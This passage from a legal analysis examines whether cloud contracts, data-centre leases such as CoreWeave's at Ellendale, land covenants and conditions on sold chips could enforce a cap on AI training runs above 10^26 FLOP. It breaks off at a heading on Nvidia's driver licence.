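A ban added to a provider's posted terms may not bind the customers with the largest training runs, because they often sign a different contract. Google's online cloud terms, for example, don't apply to a customer that has signed an offline version for the same account. CoreWeave has publicly filed redacted versions of two of its negotiated contracts with the US securities regulator. Neither published text limits the size of a training run. Both contracts include an acceptable use policy (AUP), but CoreWeave didn't file the policies with them.

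CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, defines the acceptable use policy (AUP) as the policy at a given web address, "a current version of which is attached". The natural reading is that the web page governs and the attachment records its text at signing, so CoreWeave could probably tighten the policy by changing the page. Meta might argue that it accepted only the attached version, but then it couldn't update its own data protection addendum, which is on a Facebook page and which the contract defines in the same way.

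The order of precedence gives Meta some protection. The *order form*, the document in which a customer buys specific capacity, ranks first, followed by the main agreement and then the AUP. If an order form expressly reserved a cluster for training a model above 10^26 FLOP, CoreWeave couldn't take that away by editing the AUP on its website. Meta would have a much weaker argument if the order form only listed chips and prices. The main agreement lets Meta use the services for its business operations, but subject to the agreement's other terms, which include the AUP.

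CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, is much less favourable to CoreWeave. It defines the acceptable use policy (AUP) as CoreWeave's policy "in the form attached as Exhibit B". Nothing in the published text lets CoreWeave change that form by itself, and one party normally can't alter a contract without the other's consent. The agreement also provides that only its terms govern the services. An AUP that CoreWeave posted later would therefore be a different document, to which OpenAI hadn't agreed.

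CoreWeave could respond that its standard AUP lets it change the policy by posting a new version. If Exhibit B is a copy of that AUP, OpenAI may have agreed to that term. The term would then prevail over any conflicting term in the main agreement, because this contract ranks exhibits above the main agreement, whereas Meta's ranks them below it.

I think OpenAI would have the stronger argument if this dispute arose. The same contract defines CoreWeave's technical documentation by its web address, so the parties knew how to refer to a text that could change, yet they chose a fixed attachment for the acceptable use policy. If the exhibit let CoreWeave replace it, the words "the form attached" would mean very little. The redactions leave some doubt, but on the published text CoreWeave almost certainly can't tighten the policy alone.

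| | Standard terms | Meta, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AUP applies | The posted one | Probably the posted one | The attached one |
| Can CoreWeave tighten it alone? | Yes, on the wording of the terms | Probably, unless an order form conflicts | Almost certainly not |
| What a violation amounts to | A breach of the terms | A breach of the contract | Grounds for an indemnity |

The last row of the table may matter more to OpenAI than the fixed wording. If OpenAI violates the AUP, CoreWeave's only remedy is an *indemnity*, a promise by OpenAI to cover CoreWeave's losses from claims brought by outsiders. The contract expressly rules out termination on this ground. If the two companies added a cap of 10^26 FLOP to Exhibit B and OpenAI exceeded it, CoreWeave would have no remedy unless an outsider made a claim.

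The result could be quite different if CoreWeave and OpenAI put the same cap in an order form. Under the contract, a material violation of an order form is a material breach, which can lead to termination if OpenAI doesn't cure it. The clause that limits CoreWeave to an indemnity covers only unlawful use and violations of the AUP. An order form also takes precedence over every other contract document. OpenAI would have to sign the order form, so it would presumably notice the cap. But for an operator negotiating with a customer of this size, a signed order form is a much better place for the ban than the AUP.

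The OpenAI contract also imposes lighter duties concerning other users than AWS's standard terms do. OpenAI is responsible for its users' compliance, but if a user violates the contract, OpenAI need only make "commercially reasonable efforts" to suspend that user within a reasonable time. A ban that depended on OpenAI stopping a user's run would need a firmer deadline.

### Whether the customer agreed, and to what

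OpenAI clearly agreed to a contract that its chief executive signed. Agreement is less certain when a customer has only clicked a button or started using a service. CoreWeave's *Spot Services Terms* take effect when the customer clicks to accept them, when it first uses the computing, or when an order form takes effect, whichever comes first. American courts readily enforce terms that a customer has clicked to accept. If the customer only used the service, courts ask whether it knew of the terms or had reasonable notice of them.

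In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the federal appeals court in New York held that people who downloaded free software hadn't agreed to terms they could see only by scrolling past the download button. But in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the same court held that a company that queried a database every day, and received the terms with each answer, couldn't keep taking the data while claiming not to have agreed. A company that rents thousands of chips, and has lawyers to read the terms, looks much more like Verio than like Netscape's users.

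A ban that the provider adds later by posting it online is easier to challenge. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms that the company had put on its website without telling him. The court reasoned that customers have no duty to keep checking whether the other side has changed the contract. AWS and CoreWeave try to create that duty in their terms, so a court might decide differently in their case. A New York court also needn't follow the ruling. The provider can avoid the argument by emailing customers about the new ban and making them click to accept it. For AWS in the United States, an arbitrator would usually decide the question, because the Customer Agreement sends most disputes to arbitration.

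The wording also has to be definite enough to enforce. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), New York's highest court refused to enforce a lease renewal at a rent "to be agreed", but indicated that a method for calculating the rent, or an outside standard, would have been enough. This is a good reason to include a fallback formula in a FLOP cap, so that a court doesn't have to invent its own measure if the customer's records are missing. A ban on "irresponsible" or "dangerously large" training would give the court nothing to calculate. Judges treat striking out a whole clause as a last resort, so the court might not do that, but it could easily choose the customer's narrower reading.

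### Unfair terms between businesses

Laws against unfair contract terms mainly protect consumers, not businesses such as a developer renting a cluster. A business in the United States can argue that a term is *unconscionable*, which usually requires showing both that it had no real choice and that the term is grossly one-sided. Courts seldom accept this argument from a commercial customer that has lawyers and could use another supplier.

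English law gives businesses a little more help. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that deals on its own standard terms can't rely on them to provide something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected, unless the term is reasonable. A use restriction that was in the contract from the start would probably pass, because the customer knew what it was buying. But if a customer committed to three years of computing for training, and the provider banned large runs after six months while still charging for the chips, the customer could argue that the service was now substantially different. These controls don't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it.

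The EU Data Act's rules on unfair terms that one business imposes on another concern access to data, its use and related remedies, so they would seldom cover a limit on training size. Some national laws in the EU are stricter, and German courts in particular review standard terms between businesses for fairness.

In Australia, AWS has already had to limit its right to change terms. If a contract counts as a small business contract under Australian law, AWS must give at least 30 days' notice of any change it reasonably judges to be materially adverse to the customer. A well-funded AI laboratory with a small staff might qualify, because a company with fewer than 100 employees can meet the Australian definition whatever its turnover. But notice would only give the laboratory time to move or object, and wouldn't invalidate the ban.

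### Henderson and Lemley's objection

Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford make the best-known argument that AI terms of use are hard to enforce. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they examine the restrictions that developers place on models and their outputs, such as bans on spreading disinformation or training a competitor, and conclude that many may be unenforceable. If their reasoning extended to chip rental, an operator's training ban might also be unenforceable.

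Most of Henderson and Lemley's argument about developers' licence terms doesn't extend to cloud contracts. They begin with copyright, which they argue probably doesn't protect model weights or most outputs. If so, the developer may own nothing that it can license on conditions. A cloud provider doesn't need copyright to set conditions, because its right to keep people off its chips doesn't depend on who owns the resulting model.

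They also argue that federal copyright law may override the contract claims that remain. Courts have sometimes refused to let a company use a contract to create what amounts to its own copyright. For example, in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York rejected a lyrics website's contract claim accusing Google of copying its transcriptions. This is a problem for a term that forbids training on a model's outputs, because the complaint is essentially about copying text. The same objection should fail against a promise not to perform more than 10^26 operations on somebody else's machines, because that promise has nothing to do with copying.

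Their doubts about computer-misuse law apply to both kinds of ban. The main federal statute targets people who enter systems without authorisation, and the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A customer with a valid account who runs a forbidden job has probably broken a contract without committing computer misuse. Its legal position would be worse if it found a way back in after the provider closed the account.

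Henderson and Lemley think that terms designed to suppress competition are even less likely to be enforceable than terms against harmful use. This applies at least partly to rented machines. A provider that trains its own models would invite objections if it banned only its rivals' training. Applying the same cap to every customer would avoid those objections and, along with a stated safety reason, would make the contract stronger.

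They observe that developers have suspended accounts for breaking their terms but, at the time of writing, had never sued for damages or an order to stop. The suspensions are also hard to study. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

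This record is discouraging for a model developer, because a customer whose account is closed can keep the outputs and go on training with them elsewhere. Suspension is more effective for a cloud provider, because the training run needs the provider's chips. A customer that has saved a partly trained model may be able to continue with another supplier, but it must first find a comparable cluster. An operator on standard terms could therefore seriously disrupt a banned training run before any court ruled on the ban. CoreWeave can't do this to OpenAI, because their contract doesn't allow it to suspend service for a violation of the acceptable use policy.

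## Writing the ban into a data-centre lease or colocation agreement

CoreWeave, a cloud provider, rents data centres in Ellendale, North Dakota, from Applied Digital, a data-centre company. A training ban in the lease would bind CoreWeave directly, and it could reach the AI developers who use CoreWeave's chips if the lease also required CoreWeave to impose the ban on them.

In May 2025, two Applied Digital subsidiaries leased CoreWeave two buildings with a combined capacity of 250 megawatts. Applied Digital (2025) expected about $7 billion in revenue from the two leases. Each runs for about 15 years, and CoreWeave can extend it three times by five years (Applied Digital, *Form 8-K*, 2025). CoreWeave leased a third building, of 150 megawatts, that August. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains a redacted copy of this third lease. The lease shows what a landlord concedes to a tenant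 of this size, so it is a good test of whether a landlord could forbid a workload.

### What the tenant may do

A landlord could put a training ban in a *permitted-use clause*, which lists what the tenant may do on the premises, or in a *prohibited-use clause*, which lists what the tenant may not do. A permitted-use clause that allowed only inference would rule out training without mentioning it. An express prohibition is safer, because courts tend to resolve doubts about a use clause in the tenant's favour.

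The August lease lets CoreWeave install and operate computer equipment and permits "general datacenter use". Training a model is an ordinary use of a data centre, so CoreWeave and its customers may do it at any scale. CoreWeave needs the landlord's consent only for other uses. It may not damage the building or its systems, or interfere with signals to antennas on the property. A large training run can make power demand jump as thousands of chips start and stop together. If this damaged the electrical plant, the landlord could object, but CoreWeave could smooth the load and continue the run.

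Commercial leases also usually require the tenant to obey the law. If a legislature banned training runs above a certain size, a larger run would breach both the lease and the statute, and the landlord could act without waiting for a regulator. The California and New York laws on frontier models don't set a maximum size, so this clause currently gives landlords no extra power over training.

The Ellendale lease defines "Applicable Laws" unusually broadly, to include private restrictions on the land "now or hereafter affecting the Property". The landlord might therefore try to record a training ban against its own land and insist that CoreWeave obey it as a law. This would probably fail, because the landlord has promised not to cause "the passage of any Applicable Laws" that limit the permitted use without CoreWeave's consent. The landlord could argue that "passage" covers statutes but not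 deed restrictions, which are recorded, and CoreWeave could respond that the lease uses the same defined term in both places. The promise also stops the landlord from getting a local council to ban large training runs at the site.

Landlords often keep a separate set of building rules, which they can change without renegotiating the lease. At Ellendale, the landlord can change the rules in good faith for safety, cleanliness or good order. A landlord worried about dangerous AI might describe a training cap as a safety rule, but a new rule may not interfere with the permitted use, and the lease prevails if the two conflict. Only breaches of the seven rules labelled "Critical to Operations" can lead to a default.

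### Limits on power and heat

A landlord can limit a tenant's electricity without asking what the tenant computes. Nearly all the power a chip draws becomes heat, so a limit on cooling has much the same effect. The August lease provides 25 megawatts to each of six data halls, and CoreWeave pays rent by the kilowatt.

These limits are far too high to prevent a large training run. Epoch AI projects that the Ellendale campus will eventually use 400 megawatts for computing and perform 10^21 operations per second in an 8-bit format. At 40 per cent utilisation, and with the same chips throughout, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly this long:

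| Space used | Power | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One data hall | 25 megawatts | 46 days |
| The third building | 150 megawatts | 8 days |
| The whole campus | 400 megawatts | 3 days |

The landlord would have to limit CoreWeave to about 3 megawatts to make the run last a year. This would also prevent most inference and cost the landlord nearly all its rent. Power caps are therefore a poor substitute for a use restriction, except in a small building.

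The lease also allows CoreWeave to take over the landlord's electricity contract if the utility agrees. The landlord would then have no rights under that contract, so it would lose some of its practical control over the supply. BCLP also describes "technology-proofing" clauses, which may let a tenant's power limit rise substantially during the lease if the parties agree how to share the cost of upgrading the building.

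### Whether the landlord knows who the customers are

A landlord usually reserves the right to approve a new tenant or subtenant. Under CoreWeave's Ellendale lease, a request for consent must name the proposed tenant or subtenant, describe the main terms of the deal and include their financial statements. The landlord may not unreasonably refuse, and CoreWeave can make some transfers without consent.

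CoreWeave can let customers, including AI developers, install their own equipment in the building under colocation agreements without the landlord's consent. It probably also doesn't need consent to rent its chips to developers over the internet, because those developers don't occupy any space. The published lease doesn't require CoreWeave to give the landlord a list of these customers. Little is publicly known about who uses the site, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user but marks this as speculative.

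Applied Digital probably knows something about at least one customer. In March 2026, CoreWeave refinanced debts connected with the first two buildings and moved part of the space to a subsidiary. It agreed to guarantee the subsidiary's obligations if certain events occurred, such as the end of the subsidiary's contract with "its Colocation Customer". CoreWeave must report any such event to Applied Digital and send copies of the relevant agreements, according to Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026). The guarantee doesn't identify the customer, which could be an AI developer or even another CoreWeave company. These reports would help Applied Digital judge whether its rent would be paid, but they wouldn't show what anyone was computing.

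A landlord can impose a ban without knowing every customer's name by requiring the tenant to include the ban in its own contracts. The August lease already does something similar by requiring colocation customers to comply with the lease, so they would have to comply with any training ban in it. The lease also bars CoreWeave from letting anyone use the space in return for fees based on that person's profits. This rule protects the tax position of real estate investment trusts, a type of property company that may own the building. Although the rule is unrelated to AI, it shows that CoreWeave will accept restrictions on its dealings with other companies when the landlord has a strong enough reason to ask for them.

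### Inspection and confidentiality

Landlords commonly reserve a right to enter for inspection and repairs. Applied Digital redacted the terms on landlord access from the August lease and left out the schedule that qualifies them, so outsiders can't tell when its staff may enter the data halls. Under other clauses, the landlord maintains the cooling and power distribution equipment and operates the key cards and cameras, so it has a regular presence in the building.

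A walk through the data halls reveals little about what the chips are computing, so the landlord would also need the right to inspect records such as chip-hours and job schedules. CoreWeave's contracts with its customers may require it to keep that information secret.

Confidentiality clauses can also stop a landlord from sharing what it learns. Applied Digital redacted this entire clause too. A landlord that wanted to enforce a training ban would need an exception that let it show records to an independent auditor and, if necessary, to a court. Tenants may resist, since they increasingly expect to do the auditing themselves. According to BCLP, leases and colocation agreements now routinely give tenants the right to check where their data is.

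### Default and the time to cure

Even if the August lease contained a training ban, CoreWeave could break it for a time without being in default. Under the lease's default clause, a tenant that breaks a term other than the duty to pay is generally in default only if the breach continues for a set number of days after the landlord gives written notice. If the tenant can't reasonably fix the problem in that time, it avoids default by starting to fix it and continuing diligently.

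Applied Digital redacted the number of days CoreWeave has to cure a breach. If it is 30, as is common in commercial leases, a customer using the whole building could finish three runs of 10^26 FLOP before the first one put CoreWeave in default. CoreWeave could also argue that it had cured the breach because the run was over. The landlord could use the lease's remedies, including ending the lease, only after a default.

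A ban therefore needs its own cure period. It also has to cover people who use the building remotely. A clause might read:

> Tenant shall not perform a Restricted Run at the Premises or allow anyone else to do so, whether in person or remotely. The Permitted Use excludes Restricted Runs. Tenant shall include this restriction in every contract that gives another person use of the Premises or of equipment there. Tenant cures a breach only if the Restricted Run stops within 24 hours of Landlord's notice and does not resume at the Premises.

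The definition of a Restricted Run could use the same 10^26 FLOP cap as a cloud contract, but the count has to include computing by the tenant's customer and its affiliates, because the customer is often the company training the model. If the count included only the tenant's own computing, customers of a tenant such as CoreWeave could train models of any size.

### Promises that protect the tenant

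*Quiet enjoyment* is a landlord's promise that neither the landlord nor anyone whose rights come from the landlord will disturb the tenant's use of the premises. The Ellendale landlord promised quiet enjoyment "in conformity with the Permitted Use", which includes training. The landlord would probably break this promise if it locked the doors or reduced the cooling to stop a lawful training run. The May lease for the 100-megawatt building contains the same wording.

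The promise of quiet enjoyment wouldn't prevent a landlord from enforcing a ban that was in the lease from the beginning, because the promise is subject to the lease's other terms and a forbidden run would fall outside the permitted use. But a landlord that tries to impose the ban later is likely to be in breach itself.

Borrowing by the landlord may also lead to new restrictions. Developers borrow heavily to build data centres, and if they default, the lender can take over the building and sell it. If the mortgage ranks ahead of the lease, the new owner may be able to remove the tenant or demand different terms. Large tenants guard against this with a *subordination, non-disturbance and attornment agreement* (SNDA). The tenant accepts that the mortgage ranks first and agrees to treat whoever takes over as its landlord, and the lender agrees in return to honour the lease.

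At Ellendale, the lease ranks below a mortgage only if the lender gives CoreWeave an SNDA. Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation already had a mortgage over the property, and CoreWeave negotiated a right to terminate the August lease if the bank didn't provide an SNDA in time and the mortgage remained in place. A lender that took over the building would therefore have to accept CoreWeave's right to train there. The landlord also generally can't sell the property to one of CoreWeave's competitors, so a rival cloud provider would find it hard to become CoreWeave's landlord and put pressure on it.

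An SNDA could also protect a training ban. If the ban was in the original lease, the lender would take over the lease, ban included. But the lender might not care about enforcing the ban, and could agree with the tenant to drop it if the building was worth more without it.

### When a landlord can add a ban

The best time for a landlord to obtain a ban is before signing the lease, when it can still refuse to let the building without one, subject to any law that limits refusals. But a landlord that needs a large tenant may have little bargaining power. When CoreWeave signed the two May leases, Applied Digital also gave it warrants to buy about 13 million Applied Digital shares at $7.19 each. A landlord willing to offer shares to secure a tenant was unlikely to risk losing it by insisting on a ban.

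The Ellendale landlord can't add a ban on its own after the lease is signed. The August lease allows only written changes signed by the party they would bind, so CoreWeave would have to sign any new restriction on how it uses the site. CoreWeave has little reason to agree unless it gets something in return, such as lower rent or more power.

Renewal is normally another chance to negotiate, but CoreWeave's options let it extend on the existing terms, except for the rent. Applied Digital planned to begin delivering the first of the May buildings in late 2025, so with a 15-year term and three extensions, CoreWeave could stay there until about 2055 without accepting a training ban. However, the landlord can reject an extension if CoreWeave has an uncured default when it exercises the option or when the extension is due to start.

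An English business tenant with a statutory right to renew has similar protection even without an option in the lease. If the parties can't agree on terms, a court decides them. In *O'May v City of London Real Property* (1982), the House of Lords held that the party seeking a change from the old lease must justify it as fair and reasonable. A landlord might be able to justify a new ban with evidence of a specific danger to the building, but would have more difficulty if its concern was that AI might harm people elsewhere.

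The landlord may get a better opportunity when the tenant wants a favour. The refinancing in March 2026 required the landlord to sign several documents, including an amendment that suspended the lease of two data halls so that CoreWeave's subsidiary could lease them instead. Applied Digital received CoreWeave's guarantees and the promise of a $50 million letter of credit (a bank's undertaking to pay). It could also have asked for a limit on training, although CoreWeave might have refused or arranged its financing differently.

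This leverage is weaker when the landlord has promised not to withhold consent unreasonably. In *Kendall v. Ernest Pestana* (1985), California's highest court said that a landlord can't reasonably refuse an assignment just to get a higher rent than the lease provides. A North Dakota court needn't follow that decision, but CoreWeave could use the same reasoning against a landlord that demanded a training ban before approving a routine transfer. The landlord has more freedom to demand a ban when the tenant asks for something the lease doesn't provide, such as another building.

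### Colocation agreements

Smaller colocation customers usually have less protection than CoreWeave has at Ellendale. Equinix is one of the largest colocation companies, and some of its customers have filed their master agreements with the US securities regulator. These agreements grant a licence to occupy space, disclaim any lease, and require the customer to follow Equinix's policies, including later amendments. An operator with such an agreement could try to add a training ban by changing its policies, whereas the Ellendale landlord can't add one by changing its building rules.

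The customer could still object that such policies are about running the building safely, and that it never agreed to let the operator decide what its own servers compute. A court might well accept this if the operator had sold the space for AI training. The operator would have a stronger case if the original agreement stated that its policies could restrict types of computing, but it would still have to use that power in good faith.

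BCLP reports that customers with several sites increasingly sign one master agreement and then a shorter order for each site. An operator that put a ban in the master agreement could apply it to every site without negotiating it again. If the ban were only in one site's order, the customer could move the forbidden run to another of the operator's sites.

### The government as landlord

In January 2025, the US government planned to use its position as a landlord to influence AI development. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 told the Departments of Defense and Energy to each look for at least three sites that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centres. The companies would have to pay for the construction, accept security conditions, and evaluate the national-security implications of models developed on the sites.

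The order didn't propose a maximum size for training runs, and a strict cap would have defeated its main purpose, which was to get large AI data centres built in the United States. But under the order, a lease could set conditions on the AI model as well as the building. A private landlord could do the same by allowing large runs only if the developer met specified security standards and had an outside body test the model.

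President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, which was intended to speed up data-centre permits. The new order kept the policy of offering federal land but dropped the requirement to evaluate models. The next day, the Department of Energy named four sites for AI data centres and energy projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The new order doesn't require conditions on training, so unless another law imposed them, the department, like Applied Digital, would have to negotiate them before signing each site's lease.

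Unlike a private landlord, the federal government can change the law during the lease. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court held that the government isn't liable under its contracts for the effects of its public and general acts. A nationwide limit on training would therefore probably bind a company on federal land without entitling it to damages under its lease. The government has less protection if a new law mainly releases it from its own promises. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Court held it liable after new banking rules broke its commitments to particular savings institutions. A statute that restricted training only on land the government had already leased for that purpose could expose it to a similar claim.

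## Binding later owners of the land and the hardware

Suppose a data-centre company owns two neighbouring plots, A and B. It sells Plot A to a buyer who promises that nobody will train a model there using more than 10^26 FLOP. The buyer then sells the plot to someone who has made no such promise. Under contract law alone, the new owner could train a model of any size. The data-centre company might have a claim against the original buyer, but that wouldn't stop the new owner.

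Under land law, a promise about land can bind later owners as well as the person who made it if it qualifies as a *covenant running with the land*. Chips and other movable goods have no general equivalent, so a supplier that wants to restrict later owners has to use other means, such as a software licence, or keep ownership of the chips.

### The tests for a land covenant

The best-known case on these covenants concerned the garden in Leicester Square in London. Its owner, Tulk, sold the garden in 1808 and kept several houses around it. The buyer promised, for himself and later owners, to keep the garden open and free of buildings. The garden changed hands several times before Moxhay bought it and claimed the right to build there. His deed contained no such promise, but he admitted knowing about the earlier one. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), the High Court of Chancery upheld an order stopping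 him from building.

The judge, Lord Cottenham, reasoned that an owner could otherwise never sell part of its land without risking the value of the rest. He also thought it unfair for a buyer to pay a low price because of a restriction and then resell the land the next day, free of the restriction, for more. Both points apply to the company that sold Plot A. Its deed might say:

> No owner or occupier of Plot A shall perform, or allow anyone else to perform, a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP using equipment on Plot A. This restriction is for the benefit of Plot B and binds every later owner and occupier of Plot A.

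An American court would traditionally apply these tests before ordering a later owner to obey:

1. **Intent.** The original parties must have meant the promise to bind later owners. The last sentence of the sample covenant settles this.
2. **Notice.** The later owner must have known of the promise or had the means to discover it. Recording the deed in the public land records is normally enough, because the law treats buyers as knowing what a proper search would reveal.
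3. **Touch and concern.** The promise must affect the land itself, and not merely the business or personal interests of whoever owns it.
4. **A proper holder.** The person suing must be entitled to the benefit of the promise. Traditionally, this meant owning land that the promise benefits.

A claim for damages may also require a particular legal relationship between the original parties, called *privity*. The rules vary so much that *The Touch and Concern Doctrine and the Restatement (third) of Servitudes* describes its author's first attempt to teach them as "a nightmare". The sample covenant should satisfy most versions, because the parties made it as part of a sale of land. In any case, the company would probably rather have an order stopping the run than damages.

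English law also requires the covenant to be negative, meaning that the owner can comply without doing or spending anything. A ban on large training runs meets this requirement, but a duty to keep computing records or pay for an auditor doesn't. The new owner of an English site might therefore have to obey the ban without having to help anyone check that it does.

### Whether a training ban concerns the land

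The sample covenant limits what anyone may do on Plot A, whoever owns it, so a buyer would probably pay less for the plot. The covenant may also benefit Plot B, because the jumps in power demand from a large run could disturb a data centre there that depends on the same substation.

An owner of Plot A could respond that the ban has little to do with either plot. Inference on the same chips would produce much the same heat and noise as training. If the fear is that the finished model might be dangerous, its developer can copy it to another continent within hours, so the owner of Plot B is no safer than anybody else. If the owner of Plot B is a rival developer, the ban protects its business rather than its land.

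Courts have disagreed about whether covenants that mainly protect a business bind later owners of the land. In *Norcross v. James* (1885), the highest court of Massachusetts refused to hold a later owner to a promise not to quarry stone in competition with a neighbour, because it thought the promise only kept a competitor out of the market. The court changed its mind in *Whitinsville Plaza v. Kotseas* (1979) and allowed reasonable covenants against competition to run with the land. In a 1952 dispute between ironmongers, an English court had already held that a ban on a competing shop could benefit the shop across the street.

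Under the traditional test, a court could plausibly enforce the sample covenant if the deed tied it to the shared power supply and engineers supported that link. Enforcement would be much less likely if the covenant's only purpose was to protect the public from AI, because that benefit has no connection with Plot B.

A ban that is harder to evade may also be less about the land. If the covenant counted a model's training everywhere, as a cloud contract can, whether a small job on Plot A was allowed would depend on what its developer had done in other buildings. The covenant would then look more like a rule about a company. The sample covenant avoids this by counting only operations on Plot A, but that lets a developer evade the ban by splitting a run between sites.

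The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Property (Servitudes)* (2000) would make the covenant easier to enforce. A Restatement is a summary of the law by judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts can choose whether to follow it. This one drops the "touch and concern" requirement and treats a covenant as valid unless it is illegal, unconstitutional or against public policy, for instance because it unreasonably restrains trade. A training ban with a stated safety purpose would have a good chance of being upheld under this rule.

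However, the Restatement partly describes what its drafters thought the law should be. Scarpato (2013) calls it "plainly normative", and Elia finds that American courts have only sometimes accepted this kind of reform. A training covenant is therefore safer if it also satisfies the older test.

### Neighbours, cities and charities

The company that sold Plot A can hold the benefit of the covenant because it still owns Plot B. A city council or an AI safety charity may own no land nearby, so any benefit it held would belong to the organisation and not to a piece of land. Lawyers call this a benefit *in gross*, and English courts have refused to enforce restrictive covenants held in gross against later owners.

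The London County Council allowed a builder, Morris Allen, to lay out a road in return for a promise not to build on two plots reserved for extending the streets. Emily Allen took over one of the plots and built three houses on it. In *London County Council v. Allen* (1914), the Court of Appeal dismissed the council's claim against her because the council had no land for the promise to protect. The judges were willing to assume that she had known about the promise, but held that this made no difference. Morris Allen remained liable because he had made the promise himself, and he had to pull down a wall on the other plot.

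One of the judges, Scrutton, called it "very regrettable" that a public body couldn't enforce a restriction made for the public benefit merely because it owned no land in the neighbourhood. He also discussed an earlier case in which a brewer enforced his exclusive right to supply a pub with beer against the pub's later owner. He pointed out that the brewer could brew anywhere, so the promise didn't relate to any particular land of his. An AI company that wanted only to hold back a competitor would be in much the same position as the brewer.

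| Who holds the benefit | England | Traditional American rule | Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring owner | Yes, if the ban benefits its land | Yes, if the ban benefits its land | Yes |
| City with no land nearby | Only under a statute | Doubtful; varies by state | Yes, if it has a legitimate interest |
| Charity with no land nearby | Only under a statute | Doubtful; varies by state | Yes, if it has a legitimate interest |

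Some statutes let English councils bind later owners of land. For example, a landowner seeking planning permission can accept a *planning obligation*, which may restrict how the land is used. A council that wanted to limit AI training this way would need a planning reason, such as strain on the local grid, and a general fear of AI probably wouldn't be enough.

The City of Denton is in a better position than the London County Council was, because it owns the land under Core Scientific's data centre. If the city sold that land and kept an adjoining plot, it could try to attach a covenant to benefit that plot. A charity could buy a narrow strip beside a data centre for the same purpose, but a court would ask whether the covenant made the strip more useful or valuable.

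In a state that follows the Restatement, the charity wouldn't need the strip, but its deed should still state that the benefit is in gross, to avoid a dispute over whether it belongs to land. In *J. Albert Lynch v. Town of Pelham*, a New Hampshire trial court treated covenants without that wording as belonging to land and ruled that a trustee who owned no benefited land couldn't enforce them, a ruling the trustee appealed.

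### How conservation groups solved this problem

Conservation charities faced the same difficulty. They wanted to stop later owners from building on farmland or demolishing historic houses, but they seldom owned neighbouring land. Courts were reluctant to make an exception for them because a restriction can last for generations, and a holder with no land nearby may be hard to find when an owner wants to negotiate its removal. A general exception would also have let any private group impose its preferences on land indefinitely.

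American legislatures solved the problem with *conservation easements*. The Uniform Conservation Easement Act of 1981, a model law that many states have adopted, makes these restrictions valid even if the holder owns no land that benefits from them and the benefit doesn't touch or concern any land. But the holder must be a public body or a suitable charity, and the restriction must serve a purpose such as protecting nature, farmland, water quality or historic buildings. A restriction on a data centre's water use might qualify, but a limit on AI training for safety reasons would not.

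Landowners in England have been able to make *conservation covenants* under the Environment Act 2021 since September 2022. Government-designated bodies, including councils and charities, can hold them. Unlike ordinary English covenants, they can bind later owners to positive duties as well as bans. But they must conserve the land's natural environment or heritage for the public good, so a ban on AI training wouldn't qualify either.

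A legislature could pass a similar statute for AI safety covenants. It would have to decide which organisations could hold them, and whether a covenant could require an owner to keep records for an inspector. Without such a statute, a charity in England can't bind later owners to a training limit unless it owns land that benefits from the limit.

### How land covenants end

Even a covenant that runs with the land can end. The holder can release it, perhaps for money, and it normally ends if the same person comes to own both plots. In the United States, a lender whose mortgage ranks ahead of the covenant can usually extinguish it by foreclosing. The seller of Plot A can guard against this by recording the covenant before the buyer mortgages the plot, or by getting the lender to accept it. Some states limit how long covenants last. North Dakota, where Applied Digital's campus stands, caps many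 land restrictions at 99 years.

American courts may refuse to enforce a covenant if conditions have changed so much that it can no longer achieve its purpose. A limit of 10^26 FLOP seems especially vulnerable to this argument. If it was meant to keep the most capable models off the site, and those models later required 10^29 FLOP, the owner could argue that the covenant now blocked only ordinary work. The argument would be weaker if the limit was meant to protect a shared substation. A fixed expiry date or a regular review of the limit would reduce the problem.

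In England, the Upper Tribunal can modify or discharge a covenant that is obsolete, or that blocks a reasonable use of the land without substantially benefiting the holder. It can also order compensation for the holder. Alternatively, an owner can ask a court to declare that nobody is entitled to enforce the covenant. Bath Rugby did this with a 1922 covenant over its ground, and Matthews heard the case at trial. The club won on appeal because the deed had not attached the benefit of the covenant to identifiable land (Nugee 2021). The sample covenant names Plot B so that the benefiting land can be identified.

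### Conditions on chips that somebody has bought

A chip supplier could sell its chips on condition that nobody uses them in a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The first buyer would breach the contract by ignoring this condition. But if it resold the chips, the new owner would not have agreed to the condition, and the rules that let covenants bind later owners of land don't apply to movable goods. The Court of Appeal pointed out in the London County Council case that a buyer of goods doesn't become bound by a restriction just by knowing about it.

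Patents don't solve this problem either, as the US Supreme Court made clear in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at about 20 per cent off to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. It also fitted a microchip that prevented reuse. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, defeated the microchip, refilled the cartridges and sold them. These companies had no contract with Lexmark, so it sued them for patent infringement.

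In Impression Products v. Lexmark, the US Supreme Court held that selling a product uses up the seller's patent rights in it, whatever conditions the seller attaches. Lexmark's restrictions might still bind its own customers under contract law, but they didn't bind later owners of the cartridges. The court relied partly on an earlier case in which a company had sold microprocessors on condition that buyers combine them only with that company's parts, and the patent holder couldn't sue a buyer for infringement for ignoring the condition. The rule also applies when a licensed manufacturer, rather than the patent holder, makes the sale.

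A chip supplier could require every buyer to obtain the same promise from the next buyer. If one of them resold the chips without obtaining it, the supplier could sue that seller, and perhaps a buyer who knowingly encouraged the breach, but an innocent buyer could use the chips freely.

### Nvidia's licence for GeForce drivers

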